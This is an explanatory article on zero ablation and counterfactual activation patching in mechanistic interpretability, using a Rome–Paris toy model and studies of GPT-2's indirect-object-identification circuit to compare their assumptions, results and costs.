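# Zero ablation and counterfactual activation patching: two ways to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour

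## What the two methods do inside a model

Zero ablation and counterfactual activation patching are used to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In both methods, a researcher runs the model, overwrites the output of one internal part, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Counterfactual activation patching (counterfactual patching for short) replaces it with the output that the same part gives on a second prompt, which differs from the first only in some chosen respect, such as the landmark in "The Louvre is in".

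Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for a behaviour. A common first step is to overwrite parts one at a time.

### Components, the running sum and logits

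A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and then updates these vectors in a stack of layers.

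Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. For example, a head at the word "in" can carry over information from the position of "Colosseum". The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate MLPs with retrieving stored facts and attention heads with routing information. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

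Components add to the vector they receive; they do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer on this fact. Every token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which begins as the token's own starting vector. Each component takes its input from the sum so far and adds a vector of its own. After layer ℓ the sum is

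stream(ℓ) = start + [heads(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [heads(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where heads(1) is itself a sum with one term for each head in layer 1. Engineers usually write the heads of a layer as a single stacked operation, but Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices and showed that the two forms are equivalent. A researcher can therefore change one head's term and leave its neighbours' terms alone. The vector that a component contributes at one token position is its activation, written A(x) for component A on prompt x.

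Each component computes its term in the sum nonlinearly from what the stream holds at that point, so changing an early component alters what later ones add. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before components use it. To learn how a component affects the answer, one therefore has to rerun the model with that component altered.

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes no probability, so a single logit has no natural zero point. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. With a gap of 3, one token is about 20 times as likely as the other. Researchers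 subtract the logit of a chosen wrong answer from that of the right answer and call the result the logit difference, for example logit("Rome") minus logit("Paris"). A positive value means the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", and zero means it gives them equal probability.

### The procedures, run by run

Zero ablation needs one prompt and two runs.

1. In the normal run, the researcher feeds in the prompt and records a score, such as the logit of the right answer.
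2. In the ablated run, the researcher feeds in the same prompt, sets one component's activation to zeros, lets everything after it compute as usual, and records the score again.

Counterfactual patching needs two prompts and three runs. The clean prompt is the one that shows the behaviour. The counterfactual prompt is its matched partner, which calls for a different answer. (Many papers call the partner "corrupted", which is a little misleading, since it is often a perfectly good sentence.)

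1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and records the score.
2. In the counterfactual run, the researcher feeds in the partner and stores the activations of the components under study.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt again, swaps in one component's stored activation, and records the score.

Each activation belongs to a token position, so the two prompts must line up token for token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, achieve this by replacing the key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens. Testing every head in GPT-2 small on one prompt takes 146 runs with counterfactual patching, only one more than with zero ablation.

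One formula covers both methods. In a form close to that of Barez and colleagues, it is

effect of A on x = M(x) − M(x, with A(x) replaced by a)

where M is whatever score the researcher has chosen. Zero ablation sets a = 0. Counterfactual patching sets a = A(x′), with x′ the counterfactual prompt. Other choices of a exist: an average over many prompts (mean ablation), the activation from a prompt drawn at random (resample ablation), or the constant that harms the model's performance least (optimal ablation).

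Arora's *The Hittite problem* compares the two methods to the work of a Hittite spy who wants to know who does what in a neighbouring government. The spy cannot read the government's internal messages, which are in cipher, but can tamper with them and watch what the government then decides. Zero ablation corresponds to erasing some of the messages, and patching to giving wrong information to certain officials while everyone else gets the truth.

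The terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching, though some of these have narrower meanings elsewhere. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat patching as one kind of ablation. They count the replacement value as one of six choices in an experiment, along with others such as which token positions to alter and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. They tabulated the choices behind seven published studies and found that no two studies made the same set of choices.

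### A worked example: Rome and Paris

This example uses the Colosseum and Louvre prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda, and a toy model with invented numbers. Only two components of the model affect the logits of city names. Head A adds 3 to the logit of "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt and 3 to the logit of "Paris" on the Louvre prompt. Layer B adds 2 to the logit of every city name on both prompts. On the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" therefore has a logit of 5 and "Paris" has a logit of 2.

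| Run on "The Colosseum is in" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| A set to zero | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B set to zero | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| A patched from "The Louvre is in" | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| B patched from "The Louvre is in" | 5 | 2 | +3 |

Suppose one researcher zeroes components and measures the raw logit of "Rome". Zeroing A lowers the logit from 5 to 2, and zeroing B lowers it from 5 to 3, so both components look important, A somewhat more so. A second researcher patches in activations from the Louvre prompt and measures the logit difference. Patching A changes the difference from +3 to −3. Patching B doesn't change it, because B's output is the same on both prompts. The second result clearly better explains why the model answers Rome and not Paris.

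The second researcher changed both the replacement value and the score, and part of the precision comes from the score alone. In the row where B is zero, the logit difference is still +3 because B had been raising both cities' logits equally. The first researcher could therefore have kept the zeros and excluded B by scoring the logit difference with Paris as the rival. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about scores in general. A logit difference ignores components that raise both answers equally, whereas a raw logit can pick up components that raise many tokens at once.

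The replacement value also affects the result. Patching B would have shown no effect even with the raw logit as the score, since the logit for "Rome" stays at 5. Some cases also can't be handled by scoring the answer against a rival. Suppose the toy model also has an early component, C, which adds the same vector on both prompts (perhaps a signal that the sentence needs a place name), and that head A contributes nothing without that signal. Zeroing C then removes A's contribution as well, and the logit difference falls from +3 to 0. Patching C from the Louvre prompt changes nothing. C therefore counts as important under zero ablation, however carefully the researcher scores the answer, but never under patching with this counterfactual prompt.

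Whether C and B should count depends on what you want to explain. B helps make the model answer with a city rather than a word like "the" or "ruins". Someone studying how the model comes to name a place would want to find B, but comparing Rome with Paris doesn't reveal it.

The two methods also measure on different scales. In the table, zeroing A moves the logit difference by 3, and patching A moves it by 6. Zeroing removes the support for Rome and leaves the two cities level, while patching also adds support for Paris. Zeroing A lowers Rome's share of the two cities' combined probability from 95% to 50%, and patching A lowers it to 5%.

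### Noising and denoising

The patched run described above puts counterfactual activations into the clean run, to see what breaks the behaviour. This is noising. The opposite procedure, denoising, runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and puts clean activations into it one component at a time, to see what restores the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda use denoising as their standard set-up, and report the result as a fraction:

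(patched − counterfactual) ÷ (clean − counterfactual)

with each term a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the clean activation restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the behaviour in full. In the toy model with A and B alone, A scores 1 and B scores 0, and noising ranks the two in the same way.

They agree there because A and B work independently. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric in general, and show this with two logic gates. Suppose a component R gives the right output only if it receives the right input from both P and Q. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising P or Q alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other still carries its counterfactual value, so denoising finds only R. Now suppose R needs the right input from either P or Q. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but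 noising only one has no visible effect because the other still supplies the right input, so noising finds only R. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, in each case with everything else held at the values of the run being patched.

Like noising, zero ablation starts from a run in which the model produces the behaviour and tests which changes break it, so it too can miss a component that has a substitute. It has no counterpart to denoising because there is no second prompt on which to restore the behaviour.

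### Early uses

Some of the early zeroing experiments had to do with making models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each attention head's term in the sum by a switch that was either 1 or 0. In an English-to-French translation model they turned off the 96 self-attention heads of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, one at a time. Only 8 of them changed the quality of the translations by a statistically significant amount, and half of those 8 changed it for the better. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained a set of gates to remove heads from an English-to-Russian model. They took out 38 of 48 encoder heads for a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100. (Arora guesses that zero ablation began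 with a blog post of 2020, which is at least a year late.)

Work on induction heads used zeroing in a more explanatory way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, so a model that has seen "A B" and sees "A" again will predict "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes running small models with these heads left out. Each head's output is a term in a sum, so leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the ability to learn from earlier text in the prompt appeared to come from these heads. The paper calls the evidence for models with MLP layers "only suggestive", because the ability in those models might depend on heads and MLP layers acting together.

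Researchers still use zero ablation. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference, so the number of heads removed is unlikely to explain the drop.

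Patching came into language-model research from the statistics of cause and effect. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may affect their recovery. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of a model as the intermediate variables and gender bias as the outcome. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They then kept the nurse sentence, set one neuron to the value it takes on the man sentence, and measured how far the ratio moved. The logarithm of that ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she", so even this early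 version of the method compared one word with a specific alternative.

Vig and colleagues swapped the attention weights of attention heads, which set how much a head draws from each token, and let the model compute each head's output vector from the swapped weights. In GPT-2 small, swapping 10 heads was enough to match the effect of swapping all 144.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to facts and called it causal tracing. Their procedure is a form of denoising, with a clean run, a corrupted run and a run with one internal state restored. They produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens (the subject might be "The Space Needle"), rather than by using a matched prompt. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise cut the probability of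 the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same three runs, including the noise, to models that write by filling in masked tokens.

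*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that made matched prompts familiar, examined how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In one example, Mary and John go to a store, the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the other name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

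For each sentence, Wang and colleagues wrote a partner with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then used path patching, which swaps in activations from the partner only along chosen routes, for instance from one head straight to the logits, bypassing the other heads. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these were backups, which copy the right name only when the usual heads are out of action, much as Q stands in for P. To test the circuit, they switched off everything outside it by replacing each head's activation with its average over the three-name sentences, rather than with zeros, which had given noisy results, or with activations from a single partner prompt.

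## The case for counterfactual patching

Wang and colleagues gave the sentence about Mary and John a partner with three unrelated names, but they could have written other partners to answer different questions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, mainly because researchers can choose the partner. Two other arguments for patching are that the swapped-in activations come from real text, so they should disturb the model less than zeros do, and that a researcher can patch in two directions.

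### Changing one fact at a time

An activation can carry several facts at once. On "The Colosseum is in", a model's activations may record that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states where something is. Setting the activations to zero deletes all three facts, so if the model then stops answering "Rome", the researcher can't tell which loss was responsible. A matched prompt lets the researcher change one fact and keep the others. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples of such prompts.

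- Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark. It picks out components that track the language, while the machinery for recalling the fact may be the same for both prompts.
- Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the language and the kind of question.
- Ending the clean prompt with "in the city of" and its partner with "in the country of" keeps the landmark too, and picks out the components that determine which of its attributes the model recalls.

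(The Italian sentence may not split into as many tokens as the English one. In that case only some positions, such as the last, have an obvious counterpart.)

In the IOI task, the clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table shows only the three names from each counterfactual prompt paired with it.

| What the researcher changes | Counterfactual prompt | What patching then traces |
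|---|---|---|
| One or more names, keeping the pattern of repetition | John and Alice … John, or Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Which name comes up twice | John and Mary … Mary | The right answer and its position |
| Both names, swapped throughout | Mary and John … Mary | The right answer, but not its position |
| One name, so that none repeats | John and Mary … Alice | The detection of a repeated name |
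| All the names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything relevant to the task |

The second and third rows show how precisely the choice of counterfactual prompt can control what changes. In both rows, the right answer changes from "Mary", the second name in the original sentence, to "John". In the second row John is the first name, so the position of the answer changes too. In the third row John is the second name, so the position stays the same. A component that only records "the answer is the second name" therefore has the same output on the original and the counterfactual prompt in the third row, and patching it has no effect.

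An experiment by Zhang and Nanda on the IOI circuit shows how much this matters in practice. In Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, some early heads, including the duplicate-token and induction heads, detect that a name has appeared before. S-Inhibition heads use this information to reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Movers make the correct answer less likely.

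Zhang and Nanda tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by denoising, averaged each head's effect over 500 IOI sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed only the repeated name, as in the second row of the table, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third alone, they detected all three Name Movers and no S-Inhibition heads. Every head they detected belongs to the published circuit, but a researcher who used only one of the two partners would have missed most or all of one stage of the computation.

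Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several partners. They recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend partners that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then patches every component outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour remains.

### Activations from real text

Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a secondary advantage that counterfactual patching disturbs the model less than zero ablation does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, gives the fuller argument. It suggests that when people say a component "doesn't matter" for a task, they mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, though later components may still depend on general properties of the output, such as its usual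 size. They can't mean that the model makes no use of the output at all, because then replacing it with enormous numbers would do no harm, and in practice this would destroy the model's behaviour.

The natural way to test that claim is to replace the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement has all the usual properties of the component's activations and lacks only the connection with the current prompt. Zeroing the activation tests the different claim that deleting the component would have no effect.

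The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes three ways in which zeros, and averages too, can mislead.

Zero and mean ablation can take the model off-distribution, into internal states unlike any that ordinary text produces. Suppose a component's activations lie on a ring. Their average is then in the empty middle, and zero may be far from the ring too. Training has only shaped how later components respond to vectors that occur, so we can't predict how they will respond to these.

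The measured effect can also depend on irrelevant features of the data. For example, a model that predicts a number might have a component that is unimportant for the data under study, but replacing that component's output with its average happens to raise the model's predictions. Where the predictions are already too high, this ablation increases the error and makes the component look helpful, but it improves the score on examples where they are too low.

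The last problem is that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation that the model might rely on. The appendix gives an example with three modules in a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses the first two modules, but has learned to use the third when the second is off. Zeroing the second module triggers this fallback, so the module appears to do nothing. Swapping in its output from another input leaves the module on but with the wrong information, and performance falls. The appendix describes the example as "somewhat unrealistic", though the backup heads in the IOI circuit behave a little like the third module.

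These arguments support using real activations, whether or not they come from a matched prompt. An activation from a random sentence answers all three objections as well as one from "The Louvre is in" does. The case for using a matched prompt therefore has to rest on the control it gives over what changes.

Patching with real activations can still put the model in an unnatural state. Each swapped-in vector is one that the model does produce, but it is inserted into a run on a different prompt. If one head's output comes from the Louvre prompt and everything else comes from the Colosseum prompt, the running sum may be one that no sentence would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that altered states often diverge from the model's natural ones under a wide range of methods. They warn that such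 states can activate hidden circuits and produce misleading confirmation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists patching among the methods for which Grant, Han and colleagues showed this divergence, and adds that they also analysed when it is harmless. So Heimersheim and Nanda are right to claim only that patching takes the model *less* far from its usual states.

In a denoising experiment, a patch that damages the model can even look as if it partly restores the behaviour, because the counterfactual run starts out favouring the wrong answer. In the toy model from the previous section, the logit difference is −3 on the counterfactual prompt and +3 on the clean one. A patch that breaks the model, so that it no longer prefers either city, moves the difference to 0. On the usual scale from 0 to 1 it scores 0.5, the same as a patch that restores half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda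 warn of this weakness in the logit difference and suggest checking the logit or probability of each answer separately.

### Two directions

A researcher with two prompts can both noise and denoise. Doing both is worthwhile because each direction finds inputs that the other misses, as Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates show. Suppose again that component R takes its input from P and Q, and that the score is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The result of each patch is how far it moves the score. Patching Q always gives the same result as patching P.

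| How R uses P and Q | Noising P | Denoising P | Noising R | Denoising R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation has no counterpart to denoising. The closest equivalent is to zero everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives, but that tests the whole circuit at once and leaves the model with very little of its normal activity.

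Restoring a behaviour does not always identify every component that produces it, however. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". With random English words as the counterfactual prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the starting vectors of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron depends on the head for its clean activation, but that activation already contains the result of the head's work, so restoring it is enough to restore the answer. Counterfactual prompts that change only "Nobel" or only "Peace" could show which word each component depends on.

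Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small. They searched for the IOI circuit by both noising and denoising, then sorted the connections between components by which search found them. Connections found only by noising should belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to sums. To check this, they removed one or two connections into the same component. In the supposed AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In the OR gates, removing one did little damage, and in the sums, removing a second clearly added to the damage. The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same job, as expected of backups, while the inputs to AND gates typically came from heads with different jobs.

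The combined search also found more of what the model depends on. Removing a circuit found in both directions hurt performance more than removing an equally large one found by noising alone. But when each circuit was kept on its own, the two reproduced the model's answers about equally well, and Chen and colleagues concede that the combined search's benefits so far are largely theoretical.

Real components rarely fit a gate exactly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced the gates with a quantity that can take any value. They proved that

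effect of noising A = effect of denoising A + interaction

where the interaction is the amount by which A's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt or the counterfactual one. In the table above, P has an interaction of +1 in the AND gate, −1 in the OR gate and 0 in the sum.

They measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, using partners with three unrelated names. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0), one of the Name Movers, had the largest denoising effect, at 2.575 logits, but only the twelfth-largest noising effect, at 0.294. Four backup heads that resemble Name Movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. By contrast, all nine heads that detect a repeated name or help to do so ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The counterfactual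 sentence has no repeated name, so a signal about repetition is of little use there.

How far the two directions disagree depends on how close the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rankings of heads, where 1 means the same order. For a task on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the partner swapped the two names and 0.509 when it had three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI figure with three new names fell to 0.15. A close partner makes the choice of direction almost irrelevant, but it can also hide heads. With the names swapped, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the partner has three new names.

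### Matched prompts against noise

In the best-known comparison in this area, Zhang and Nanda tested two ways of producing the counterfactual run, a matched prompt and the random (Gaussian) noise that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing.

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49%. They restored clean MLP activations at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted prompts with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable when they used matched prompts. The peak under noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. When they restored single layers, both methods gave at most a weak peak. The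 choice of corruption can therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that facts are concentrated in the middle MLP layers.

On the 500 IOI sentences, with the logit difference as the score, patching with matched prompts identified seven heads, and patching with noise identified the same seven plus one more. The two lists differed more when the score was the probability of the right answer. With that score, head 0.10 appeared harmful to the task under noise, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that a name has been repeated.

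Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the model's normal workings as well as removing information, so they examined the Name Mover heads. On clean sentences, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When a matched prompt reversed the roles of the two names, the attention pattern reversed too but otherwise stayed the same. Under noise, the heads divided their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference in the matched-prompt run (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it in the noised run (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits a complaint in Redwood Research's work that noise takes the model off-distribution.

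The results on other tasks were mixed. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which call for a later year, patching with matched prompts identified attention heads that earlier studies had also found, while patching with noise identified a scattered and mostly different set. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, matched prompts gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Neither method gives more concentrated results every time, and a high peak does not prove that the results are accurate.

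Zhang and Nanda's study has no experiment with zero ablation in the main text or the appendices, so it does not directly show that patching is more precise than zeroing. They say only that their worry about off-distribution states extends to other methods, "including ablations". The design also differs from zero ablation. Both arms of the comparison are denoising experiments, in which the researcher patches in a clean activation and only the state of the model around it differs between the arms. In zero ablation, the surroundings are clean and the component's own output is artificial. The study therefore gives good grounds for preferring matched prompts to noise, but at most an analogy for preferring them to zeros.

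### What a matched prompt leaves out

Matching the prompts gives control, but it also means that patching reveals only components whose outputs differ between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" (answer "Germany") and "Joe Biden is the leader of" (answer "America"). This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that identify the answer as a country or the sentence as being about a political leader, because these do the same thing on both prompts. Patching missed layer B of the toy model for the same reason.

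Here too, whether this is a defect depends on the claim. Patching can show that certain heads make the model output "Germany" rather than "America", but not that they are all the heads required to complete the sentence.

Another partner prompt can reveal some of the components that the first one misses. "Angela Merkel is the wife of" keeps the person but calls for a man's name, so patching from it should expose components that make the answer a country. It will still miss components that handle what the two prompts share, such as being in English and needing an answer related to Merkel. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering every respect in which the task could vary, and stress that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt the researcher used. A component that works identically on every prompt will not show up, however many pairs the researcher tests.

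### When two components change together

Researchers usually patch one component at a time and then combine the results into an account of a circuit. This assumes that a component's effect stays about the same when another part of the circuit changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) argues that single patches are poorly suited to testing that assumption.

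The argument can be made with just two components, A and B, where A feeds into B. Let a and b be how far each component's output has moved from its value in the clean run, and suppose that B always follows A exactly unless it is patched, so that b = a. If the researcher patches A so that a = 1, B recomputes and b also becomes 1. If the researcher patches B so that b = 1, a stays at 0 because A comes earlier. Single patches can therefore only reach states where b = a or a = 0.

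Now take any theory of how a and b determine the answer, and add to it some multiple of

a × (b − a)

Patching a single component always leaves one of the two factors at zero, so the altered theory makes the same predictions as the original for every such experiment. Their predictions differ only if the researcher sets both components at once, for instance A to 1 and B to 0, which makes the extra term −1.

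A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. When B depends linearly on A, single patches impose 7 independent constraints on them, leaving 3 (30%) undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and only 16 constraints, so 71.4% of the coefficients are undetermined. These figures are for an idealised case. Kadu and colleagues prove that if B depends on A through a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

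They then examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. B's output scattered around the line, so single patches were in principle enough to distinguish any two cubic theories, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction term was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers together than when they patched one at a time. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts and tasks, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is across models.

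An interaction that is hard to see may be too small to matter, so Kadu and colleagues measured one directly in the IOI circuit. They set a Name Mover's output to various values, recorded the effect on the logit difference, and repeated this after changing the output of an S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the Name Mover's effect across 256 combinations of settings was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change for a single combination in a typical run was 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the changes stayed below the preset limits for all 8 sentence templates. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues still class the result as exploratory.

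Adding up the separate effects works well for this pair of heads, but the test covers only part of their relationship. S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and so what the Name Movers write. The experimenters removed that route by fixing the Name Mover's output, so they tested only how the two heads' outputs combine downstream.

The much larger interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found are compatible with this, since they changed the whole prompt around a head, not just one other head. Their results for groups of heads show that the combined effect can be very different from the sum of the separate effects. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit with counterfactual ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model favour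 the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has counterfactual activations.

Zeroing one component at a time has the same limitations, so they are not a reason to prefer it. The later components still recompute, the earlier ones stay as they were, and the researcher tries only one replacement value for each component.

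## The case for zero ablation

Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, but zero ablation can find them. If the answer depends on a component's output, setting that output to zero will usually change the answer. A researcher may have to score the right answer alone to see the change, because removing a component that raises both answers' logits equally leaves the difference between them the same.

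### One prompt and no contrast

Zero ablation doesn't need a second, matched prompt, which matters most for text that wasn't written as a test. In a page of continuous prose, the model predicts every word and there is no single answer to test, so it is hard to say what a matched counterfactual would be. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied why language models get worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. They zeroed each attention head in turn on the passages from four collections of reading-time data, and checked whether the model's word-by-word predictions then fitted the reading times better or worse. In one small model, removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour tended to improve the fit, but in other models the relationship was weaker or reversed.

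Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) also worked with single examples in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They set the weights of random groups of parts in image classifiers to zero, 5% or 10% of the parts at a time. From the results, they estimated how much each part contributes to the classification of a particular image, without needing a second image. The largest model had 82,944 parts.

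Zero ablation uses no partner prompt, so its result doesn't depend on which partner a researcher chooses. Two researchers who zero the same head on the same prompt and use the same score get the same number. With activation patching, Zhang and Nanda found mostly S-Inhibition heads using one kind of IOI partner and only Name Movers using another.

Zero ablation works unchanged on generated text. A model writes one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input, so a researcher can set a head's output to zero at every step and read the resulting text. This also works for heads first found by patching.

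Zeroing a part also shows what the model does without it. When the goal is to delete heads to make a model smaller, as it was for Michel and colleagues, zeroing is exact, because the zeroed model and the pruned model compute the same thing. In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' paper, a commenter argued that a clearly stated question determines the right kind of ablation, and that zeros are right when the question is how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. One of the paper's authors agreed.

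Suppose a researcher tests the IOI circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it. Averages over similar sentences may still carry the information that a name comes next, and counterfactual activations carry whatever the two prompts have in common. With zeros, the other heads give the circuit no such information, so passing the test is stronger evidence that the circuit produces the behaviour by itself, though a circuit will probably have to be larger to pass.

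Shah and colleagues caution, however, that "ablation is not removal", because setting weights or activations to zero systematically pushes the model's internal states off-distribution. They used zeros anyway, and describe their aim as predicting the effects of that shift.

### Whether zeroing is cheaper

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reviews four possible replacement values and calls zero ablation the simplest to implement. But zero ablation saves very little computing time over patching. For a model with N components, zeroing each in turn takes N + 1 forward passes per prompt, and patching takes N + 2 because it also runs the partner prompt. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the totals are 1,025 and 1,026. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a scan of all these heads on 48 prompts took 180 seconds on a single GPU. At that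 rate, running 48 partner prompts would add about 0.2 seconds.

The difference grows if the researcher follows Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to try several partners. With K partners, patching takes 1 + K(N + 1) passes, so five partners for one prompt in GPT-2 small would take 726 passes, compared with 145 for zeroing. Drawing replacements at random similarly increases the number of passes. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because the effects of individual replacements varied widely.

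A single run can zero or patch a head at every token at once, but finding out at which token the head matters requires testing each position separately. With T positions, the number of runs rises to N × T + 1 for zero ablation and N × T + 2 for patching.

| Model and text | Zeroing | Patching with one partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 144 heads, all positions at once | 145 | 146 |
| GPT-2 small, 15 tokens, one position at a time | 2,161 | 2,162 |
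| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads, all positions at once | 1,025 | 1,026 |
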